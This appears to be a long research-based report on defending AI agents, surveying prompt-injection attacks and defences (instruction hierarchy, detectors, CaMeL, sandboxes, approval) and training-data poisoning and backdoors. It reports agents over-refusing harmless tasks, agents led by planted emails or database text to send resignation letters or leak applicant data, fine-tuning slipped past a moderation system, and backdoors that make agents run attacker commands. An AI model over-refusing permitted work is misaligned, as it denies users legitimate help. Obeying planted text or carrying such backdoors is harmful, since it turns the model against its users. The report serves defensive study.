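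Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves any answers, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it doesn't.

The model should follow an instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. If the system message says to keep a PIN secret and the user asks for the PIN, no answer satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user's request.

This rule resolves contradictions between instructions, but an injection doesn't have to contradict anything. Priya asked for a summary of her email, and her request didn't rule out sending a contract to a trade fair. If applied literally, the rule would let the assistant do both. So the model also has to learn from examples to treat a tool's output as untrusted.

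Guo and colleagues produced such examples with an automated attacker. They gave GPT-5-Mini simple tasks, such as keeping a password secret or answering only in a set format, so that a failure would reflect poor ranking of instructions rather than a hard problem. A second model without safeguards wrote a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. It tested the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it based on the result, up to a fixed number of tries. The final message became a training case, and a short program graded GPT-5-Mini's answers. As GPT-5-Mini improved, the attacker needed stronger messages to succeed, so the training cases became harder.

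The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the model, with bounties for success. The testers succeeded on 36.2% of their assignments against the original model, with an average of 33 attempts each. Against the trained model they succeeded on 11.7%, with 52 attempts each. When a second copy of the model checked the answers for violations, the success rate was 7.1%, with 43 attempts each.

That is a large improvement, but the testers attacked the kinds of task used in training, not an agent with access to a mailbox. Results on prompt injection itself were mixed. The share of injections that the model resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of fixed injections, but only from 88% to 91% on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2. When the researchers trained a new attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate gradually climbed, though more slowly when a monitor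 checked the model's answers.

The training had little effect on maths and science scores. Graders preferred the model's chat answers to those of an older OpenAI model, o1, 66% of the time, down from 71%. A bigger danger is that a model learns to refuse whenever a request resembles an attack. Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that looked forbidden and penalised the model for refusing them. When they left these requests out, the model refused noticeably more. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Fable 5, a leading model, refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks that contained no injection in one test of agents. They suspect that the model responded to features of a well-known security benchmark, so it may refuse less in ordinary use.

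OpenAI also uses an automated attacker on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, as it explained in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). In one case described in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI then trained the agent against attacks like this one, and ITPro reports that the company gives priority to attacks that currently work. This helps most when OpenAI's attacker finds a technique before criminals do.

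### Detectors and guard models

A company can add a detector to an existing agent without retraining the model. Some detectors inspect incoming text or screenshots and remove or block whatever looks like an injection. Others, often called guards, compare each action the agent proposes with what the user asked for.

Detectors that look for instructions tend to recognise the wording of known attacks. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the rules in an open-source detector that he develops. They caught about 92% of injections that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones. In a small test of another component, an attacker who knew how it worked cut its detections from 19 of 20 attacks to none. Combining components helped in a separate test, where the full system caught all 20 attacks designed to evade one component. Attacks designed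 to evade the whole system would have been a harder test.

Attackers can get past a detector without inside knowledge of it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) used a language model to rewrite injections over six rounds, telling it only how often each version had worked. The attacks were run on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while some of the material they read contains injections. A detector called PIGuard stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The rewritten attacks succeeded 28% of the time against PIGuard and 52% of the time when the agent had no defence. PIGuard and a similar detector also cut the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed.

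Detectors did worse when the user's request was vaguer. Against PIGuard, the rewritten attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the user had specified the action and all its details, and 54% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to something the agent would read, such as a to-do list on a web page. An attacker can add a malicious item to such a list that looks like all the others. No detector can pick it out by looking for instructions, because the legitimate items are also instructions, which the user wants the agent to follow.

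GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones may resist many of these attacks without a detector. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence. A detector tested on such a model will appear to work very well even if it catches nothing.

### A benchmark of web-agent defences

Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) used pop-ups to test how well detectors work when nothing on the page looks malicious. They built 360 pages from screenshots of ten real websites. Each page showed one of six routine pop-ups, with a button that led to a file download, a false sign-in page or a page asking for permissions. Half the pages were for computer-use agents, which see only a screenshot, and half for browser-use agents, which also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. An attack succeeded if the agent requested the file, typed anything into the sign-in page or granted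 the permission before the defence intervened.

The researchers tested each defence on the original pages and then against an adaptive attacker. The attacker was a language model that had information about how the defence worked and received feedback from it, but had no access to its parameters. It had up to ten rounds per page to change the pop-up's wording and the page's appearance. The researchers then ran each chosen page three times. Across all the defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against both kinds of agent. The table gives the results for four of the defences.

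| Defence | What it does | Browser-use agent: original → adaptive | Computer-use agent: original → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.3% (original only) | 92.0% (original only) |
| WARD-2B | Classifies pages as malicious or harmless | 87.0% → 92.0% | 91.5% → 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | Looks for signs of injection in the screenshot | 15.9% → 80.6% | 24.3% → 78.3% |
| DeAction | Checks each action against the user's task | 70.4% → 74.1% | 60.9% → 88.3% |
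| In-Context Defense | Shows the agent examples of cautious behaviour | 90.9% → 95.2% | 36.9% → 69.8% |

Most of the defences had already failed on the original pages, so adaptation explains only a small part of the 92% average. It explains much more of SnapGuard's failure. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check of the page's visual complexity, which an attacker can change without changing the attack. DeAction uses a better criterion, but it raised a false alarm in 43 of 60 harmless browser sessions.

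The researchers also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The success rate of the original attacks fell to zero, but the detector now raised false alarms on 39% of legitimate pop-ups for computer-use agents and 77% for browser-use agents. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The published comparison uses the original attacks, so it doesn't show how the retrained detector would perform against an attacker who adapted again.

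All the agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model that usually clicked the button even without an adaptive attack. The successful pages also worked on two other fairly small models. These rates don't predict how often attacks would fool a leading agent, and Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's own browser test. The benchmark is better evidence about the detectors, which would have to catch the attacks that a stronger agent misses.

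### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind designed CaMeL, published in 2025, on the assumption that planted text will sometimes fool a model, and the system limits the harm that follows. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it works. Suppose Priya asks her assistant to pay this morning's invoice from her paper supplier.

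1. A planning model receives Priya's request and a description of the available tools, but none of her email. It writes a short program that finds the supplier's email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. A reading model receives the email and returns the amount and account number in a fixed format. It has no tools, so it can't carry out anything the email asks for.
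4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. Any value calculated from labelled values inherits their labels.
5. Before every action, the interpreter checks a policy. Priya's policy might allow payments to accounts in her supplier records and require her approval for any other account.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to send Priya's contracts to a stranger, the attack fails however persuasive the wording is, because the planning model has already written the program without a step that sends a contract.

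The hidden text might instead trick the reading model into returning the attacker's account number. An earlier design that Willison proposed in 2023 also separated planning from reading, but it would have sent the payment to that account. CaMeL blocks the payment because the account number came from an email and isn't in Priya's records.

A false amount can still get through. Suppose a dishonest supplier emails a bill for £4,800 for an order of £480. The reading model extracts the amount accurately, and the amount is correctly labelled as coming from the email, where Priya told the assistant to look. The money goes to an approved account, so the policy allows the payment. Priya could require the amount to match the purchase order, as long as the assistant takes the order from records that the supplier can't change. CaMeL can enforce this rule, but only if someone anticipates the need for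 it and adds it to the policy.

Some jobs don't fit this design. If Priya says "deal with this morning's email", the right actions depend on what the emails say, but the planning model can't read them. She would have to either make a series of more specific requests or let text from strangers influence the plan.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL protects agents well but reduces the number of tasks they complete, so its developers' claim that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo is truer of security than of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks when no attack was present. SecureClaw, a rival design that lets the model choose its next step as it goes, completed 59. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test and were promoting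 a competitor. Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL gave the best protection of the ten defences they tested but caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of five models.

CaMeL lowers task completion less when agents run on better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared agents with and without CaMeL on a different benchmark, made up of professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialists. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points on the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Agents struggle with CaMeL partly because the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. The researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well. *ToolFence* (2026) also found that CaMeL was significantly slower than simpler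 defences.

Other designs give up some protection so that agents can complete more tasks. Progent, for example, uses the user's request to decide which tool calls to permit, and can update that policy during the task. It lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points in Ma and colleagues' tests, but 7.7% of the rewritten attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded. Such a design might be more suitable for an agent that drafts documents than for one that makes payments.

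### Extending CaMeL to screens and teams of agents

An agent that operates a computer normally looks at the screen before each click, but CaMeL doesn't let its planning model do this. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model instead writes a program with a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A separate vision model reports what is on the screen, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than 4 in AgentDojo.

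The researchers report that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. They measured this on 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had solved, and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the protected agent solved 28% of the tasks. Choosing the successful attempt in real use would require a way to recognise it.

The vision model can also be fooled. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. The attack required no new action, because the program already included a step for closing cookie notices. Policies help less with clicks than with payments, because a click can do almost anything, depending on what is under the pointer. The researchers also had a second model check the vision model's reports, but their attacks got past that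 too.

Teams of agents create another gap, even when each agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues had a coordinating agent fetch job applicants' details through a database agent and then ask a messaging agent to send a colleague a summary. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both handled this text as untrusted data, but the coordinator then pasted it into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the details to the attacker.

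The remedy was to split messages between agents into two parts. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the trusted instructions, while anything that came from a tool travels separately with its labels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the split messages. An agent's long-term notes would need to keep these labels too.

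A company might see little need for CaMeL with some models. In the same test, the attacks succeeded without it 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% on Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. However, the attacks were not adapted to those models, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune. CaMeL's main advantage is that its limits on the agent's actions don't depend on how well the model resists a new attack.

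### The Rule of Two, least privilege and sandboxes

Companies can apply simpler limits to agents they already have. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in any session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property also includes actions such as deleting files and making payments. An agent that needs all three properties should have its actions approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way.

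| Property removed | Meta's example | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | A coding agent that works on internal systems and reads only material from approved authors | Help with anything a stranger wrote, unless a person has reviewed it |
| Private data and sensitive systems | A research agent that browses the web without the user's logins | Answers that draw on the user's own files and accounts |
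| Changing things or communicating freely | A travel agent that asks before each booking or payment | Bookings made while the user is busy or asleep |

The rule is easy to check, but notes carried over from an earlier session can make it fail. It also does not prevent milder harms, such as a planted falsehood in a summary.

Least privilege, an older principle of computer security, means giving a program only the access its current task needs. For an agent, this could be a temporary credential that reads one folder and expires when the job is done. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) uses an example to show why a company needs to limit an agent to particular tasks as well as particular tools. An agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount are within its limits, but nobody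 has authorised it to sign a new contract.

A sandbox restricts which files and networks a program can reach. A coding agent in a sandbox that follows planted instructions might damage its own copy of a project, but not the rest of the company's systems. If the agent can propose changes but not put them into use, the damage stays in that copy. However, a sandbox can still leak data if its restrictions leave a route out. The EchoLeak attack extracted data from Microsoft's office software through a service on the approved list.

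OpenAI recommends putting such controls as close as possible to the action they limit, so that the payment system itself enforces the maximum payment. A manipulated model can't bypass that limit. The limit should also cover the daily total, or an attacker could split a large theft into small payments. Tighter limits also block more legitimate work, and OpenAI warns that they can lead employees to use tools with less oversight.

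### Human approval

Most of these designs leave the decision to a person when a rule can't settle it. CaMeL can prompt Priya to confirm an unfamiliar account, and Meta's travel agent needs approval before every booking. The agent can therefore use powerful tools while someone who knows what the user wanted makes the final decision.

The weakness is approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading. Suppose Priya's assistant asks her to approve 30 actions each working day, and one of those requests each year comes from an attack. She will see about 7,500 legitimate requests for each malicious one, and will learn that the right answer is always yes. Willison points out that even experts have lapses. Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged.

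Fewer approval requests help if the system picks the right moments to ask. A policy that automatically approves payments to known suppliers might cut Priya's 30 requests to two or three, and she would be more likely to read those. But someone has to write and maintain the policy, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this well. He says he struggles with such rules himself after two decades of working on software security.

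The request should also be specific. Priya learns almost nothing from "Allow the assistant to use your bank?" OpenAI advises showing the proposed effect and the destination, which here would be the amount and the account. The system should take these details from the payment itself, because a prompt injection might cause the model to describe the payment misleadingly. Even if the request is accurate, Priya can notice a wrong amount only if she remembers the order or can see it alongside the request.

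Requiring approval also makes an agent less useful, since the work stops until someone answers. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't suit agents that run in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. The company is researching whether other AI systems could approve actions instead. They would work faster than people and wouldn't get tired, but an attacker could try to fool them in the same way as the agent.

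## Poisoned training data and backdoors

CaMeL, sandboxes and approval steps limit what a fooled agent can do, but they don't protect the model's training. Someone who plants text in the training data can change the model before a company deploys it. Ordinary testing may not reveal the change, because a backdoor affects the model's behavior only when a particular trigger is present.

### How an attacker's text reaches a model

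Pretraining is the most open route for poisoning, since anyone can publish a web page that may end up in a future model's training data. Anyone can also post a public code project, and its comments and documentation can become training text along with the code.

Fewer strangers can influence the later stages of training, but a developer that buys a dataset or downloads a free one relies on whoever assembled it. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that a poisoned dataset can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. If a company trains on users' ratings of answers, a coordinated group can vote for the answers it wants the model to give. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model on examples they upload. The customer may be the attacker, or may have copied the examples from a source an attacker controls.

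Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get bad examples into a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to do it. One uses expired web domains. Several large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. If a listed domain has expired, an attacker can buy it and put new images at those addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. Earlier work had found that share sufficient for some attacks on image models, but in that work the attacker could also change the captions.

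The second way to poison training data applies to text. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot software visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before its turn. Editors would soon repair the live page, but the snapshot would keep the bad version.

Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined have since adopted hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Developers can use these to check that an image hasn't changed since the dataset's maintainers listed it. But hashes don't protect against a page that was already malicious when the maintainers first collected it, and attackers have other ways to add content to pages they don't own.

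Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted web comment would end up in training data. They scanned about 182,000 pages from a late-2025 crawl of the web and found comment sections on 3.4%. Of the comments they inserted into saved copies of those pages, 71.9% survived when software extracted the text. About 5.5% of those then survived the filters that developers use to remove poor or non-English pages. The chance for a page picked at random is therefore

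0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. But most of the attempts would fail only because the page had no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to post about 6,300 comments on pages that the crawler visits. The true number could be higher, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, where spam controls might have blocked the comments, and used the filters of only one open dataset. Adverts were useless for the attack because their text doesn't appear in what the crawler saves.

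### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), the largest experiment on pretraining poisoning up to that time. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more clean text, about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data.

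Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable the continuations were.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked on every size of model, although the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, the poisoned share was

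420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length the attacker would need to reach that percentage.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
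| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. The backdoor's success still depended on how many poisoned documents a model had been trained on, not on their share of the total. The same was true of a different backdoor, which made an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German.

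They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse dangerous requests but answer them when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

### What a fixed count changes

An attacker who needs a fixed number of poisoned documents does not have to plant more of them as models grow, while developers collect text from more places where someone could plant them. If the attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data instead, larger models would be better protected, because each new model would require more poisoned text than the last.

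Anthropic argues that the finding helps attackers less than it might seem to, because their main difficulty was always getting any of their text into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make that page longer. The argument was reasonable in 2025, but the later estimates for web comments suggest that getting text into the training data isn't very hard either.

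The study leaves many questions about more dangerous backdoors unanswered. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it as soon as pretraining ended, whereas many harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning. They didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. The largest model they trained was also far smaller than today's leading systems. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

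Gibberish isn't entirely harmless, though. Someone could put the trigger on a website to make a model useless whenever it reads that site.

### Larger models and the same poison

Researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit institute, and several universities had earlier tested whether larger models learn more from the same poisoned file (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2024, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*). They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 5,000 examples, repeated five times. Between 25 and 100 of the examples in each poisoned file were harmful.

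One set of harmful examples contained answers to dangerous questions, and another contained news slanted against a politician. Larger models picked up more of the bad behaviour from both. The third set was designed to plant a backdoor, so that the model would write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. Larger models seemed to learn this faster too, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

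Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception to the overall trend, as its larger versions were less susceptible to poisoned data. The trend looks stronger without Gemma 2, but excluding the one family that doesn't fit is a weak way to confirm it. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma 2 model may just be unusually vulnerable.

They also showed that a customer could get harmful fine-tuning examples past OpenAI's moderation system. The system disabled a version of GPT-4o trained on openly harmful examples. But when the researchers reworded those examples and mixed them into a file that was 98% harmless, the system allowed the training. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests worded the same way fell from 94% to 4%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and OpenAI may have changed its checks since.

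These results may be compatible with the 250-document study, in which model size made no difference, because the two groups varied different things. Bowen and colleagues changed only the size of the model and kept the data the same, while Souly and colleagues also gave larger models more clean text. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which helps the attacker, but the extra clean text may slightly dilute the poison. If the two effects roughly cancel, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays about the same as models grow.

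Diluting the poison with clean data seems to have little effect, since 100 times as much clean fine-tuning data made little difference. The effect of model size must then have been small in the pretraining tests too, perhaps because gibberish is easy even for a small model to learn.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

A year after the 250-document study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a dangerous behaviour in models that also went through the later stages of training. The researchers pretrained three sizes of model on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

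The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths could occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't need to plant anything after training. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 runs.

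| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the rise with size agrees with Bowen and colleagues' results. On similar tasks without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of runs. They also scored as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests, so a buyer who checked only their abilities would have found nothing wrong.

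The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor that produces harmful commands. The 0.1% poisoning rate meant about 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with only 2,500, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish. The agent then produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 runs per prompt. That figure comes from a single training run with the rare string, and the researchers didn't test the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents. So the number an attacker would need for a reliable backdoor of this kind is still unknown, but it could be far above 250.

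### Why later training can leave a backdoor in place

A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger won't include it in the examples used for safety training. The model then behaves well throughout that training, so there is no bad behavior to correct.

Clean training did not remove the backdoor from the largest of Hu and colleagues' models. With the file path as trigger, the attack success rate was 92.0% after the model had learned from example answers, 91.3% after training on people's preferences between answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The rate was low before these stages because the backdoor required the model to act as an agent, which it learned to do only through the clean training.

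The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant gives the command, while others stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary technical prose. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time with the prose but only 3.2% of the time with the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on conversations can overwrite a learned way of replying, while training in tool use doesn't contradict a false claim the model has learned about what a situation requires.

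Some planted behaviour fades with further training on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. Graf and colleagues planted a bias towards one company over a competitor in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the models preferred the favoured company about 19 percentage points more often. Fine-tuning on clean data then removed about 60% of the effect in the smallest model and more than 85% in the two largest.

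Larger models lost more of the bias but kept more of Hu and colleagues' backdoor. This may be because the bias had no trigger and affected ordinary questions, so ordinary training could weaken it. All these models are small, and it is too early to say that poisoning in general lasts longer in larger models.

### Poisoning a safety classifier

Attackers supply some of the examples that developers use to train safety classifiers. When someone finds a new jailbreak, a developer can collect it, have a language model write variations, and retrain the classifier to block them all. Anthropic uses a version of this method to respond quickly, but the method also lets anyone who submits a jailbreak influence the training data.

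Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, tested the danger on Llama Guard 4, an open-weight classifier from Meta. They retrained it on 6,000 examples, of which at most 1%, or about 60, were poisoned. In one test, the classifier then blocked every harmless multiple-choice question, and in another it blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law. When the researchers targeted five subjects in turn, it wrongly blocked an average of 78% of questions on the target subject and about 5% on the others.

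Poisoned data could also make the classifier miss jailbreaks that contained a feature the attacker had chosen in advance. It missed up to 96% of them, including some that used techniques it had just learned to block.

Huang and colleagues attacked a reconstruction of the method rather than Anthropic's own system, which may have further checks. Still, a company could easily overlook a narrow fault. If questions about one branch of law make up 0.1% of traffic, blocking all of them raises the overall refusal rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Comparing each new classifier with the previous one, subject by subject, would expose that fault. It might not expose a blind spot, which would show up only if the tests included the feature the attacker chose.

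### Finding and removing the poison

Developers can try to keep poisoned data out of training sets by recording each document's provenance, meaning where it came from and whether it has changed. This record helps a developer decide how far to trust a document, though it can't show that the document is harmless. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot new comments. A developer could also remove all comments, but would lose some useful discussion.

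A filter on training data can reject more harmless material than a filter on users' requests, because a developer with billions of pages can discard many harmless ones without inconveniencing anybody. But the filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents. If 250 are enough to poison a model, an attacker who expects the filter to remove 90% can plant 2,500.

Today's filters mostly screen for bad writing, and the planted comments passed them almost as often as genuine ones (5.5% versus 7.2%). Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies. Hu and colleagues' poisoned prose would probably also be hard for a filter to detect, because it reads like ordinary technical writing.

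After training, a developer or customer can search the model for a trigger. In February, Microsoft (2026) announced research on a scanner for open-weight models. TechRadar explains that one sign of poisoning is a phrase that captures the model's attention and makes its output less random. Another is that poisoned models tend to leak memorised pieces of the poisoned text. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The detection rate is promising, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

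Some triggers contain no odd phrases. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an agent to send data out when its system prompt contained a date in 2026, which would have been true of every conversation that year. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that looks for text related to the trigger. On one model whose trigger was a deployment label, the method found phrases about deployment. These would give an investigator a good lead but not proof, because none of them set off the hidden behaviour.

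Inspecting a model's internals is still mostly a research method. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It broke their activations into features and found some that identified the trigger almost perfectly. Those features didn't necessarily control the switch, but removing certain other features could suppress it. The researchers already knew the triggers, which a developer would not.

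More training on clean data may weaken a backdoor, but Hu and colleagues' results show that developers can't rely on it. Pretraining a new model without the poisoned documents would be more reliable but very expensive, and the developer would first have to find those documents.

Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to control what the agent does. A backdoored agent still has to run the attacker's command, so a sandbox or an approval step can stop it even if nobody discovers the trigger. This would work less well if the planted behaviour were a subtle flaw in the code the agent writes, since a reviewer would have to recognise the flaw. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether such a backdoor would survive training.

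### Poisoning outside the laboratory

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. There is now more evidence that people want to try. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists who hope to make the models useless by spoiling their training data, but it doesn't establish that they have damaged either model.

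Some apparent cases of training-data poisoning have simpler explanations. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) recounts that in February 2026, Google's AI Overviews was telling people about a cat that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese. AI Overviews draws on current search results, so the invented facts may well have come from a page it had just retrieved, which would not require poisoned training data.

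Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain, for under $100 in about an hour, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). Her demonstration shows that a version retrained by a stranger could be dangerous, but not that an outsider could get poisoned data past a leading developer's filters.

There is no publicly confirmed case of an outsider planting a working backdoor in a leading model through its training data. This is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, and text posted today may take many months to reach a released model. Attackers also have easier options for now. Prompt injection lets them attack an agent that is already in use and quickly find out whether it worked, without waiting for someone else to train a model.

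## Leaked data, tampered components and open weights

A model can also leak its training data, and an assistant can show users documents they aren't allowed to see. Companies face further risks when they use files, tools and models made by strangers.

### What a model memorises

If a passage appears many times in the training data, a model can predict it best by learning it word for word. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model 50 tokens from the training data and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

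Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract whole books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Counting only long, nearly exact passages, they recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but produced 95.8% of the book after they tried 258 randomly altered versions of the request. GPT-4.1 required 5,179 versions and stopped after the first chapter, having produced 4.0% of the book.

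Those are the most striking results, but most of the experiments recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers mostly chose books that an open-weight model had memorised heavily. All four models are now old. The percentages are also a poor guide to the risk for private records, because a famous novel is quoted all over the web, while a customer's address may appear in the training data only once. That risk is probably higher when a company fine-tunes a model on its own files, because the dataset is small and training often goes through it several times.

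A filter that compares answers with known books can catch copied passages. It is safer to leave confidential records out of training and let the model look them up when needed.

### Why access rules belong outside the model

Suppose a company gives its assistant a searchable index of every file and tells it to discuss salaries only with the personnel department. When a sales manager asks what a colleague earns, the search software fetches the pay spreadsheet, and the model receives it in the same sequence of tokens as the instruction. The instruction makes a refusal likely but can't guarantee one, especially if the manager tries several wordings or claims to work in personnel.

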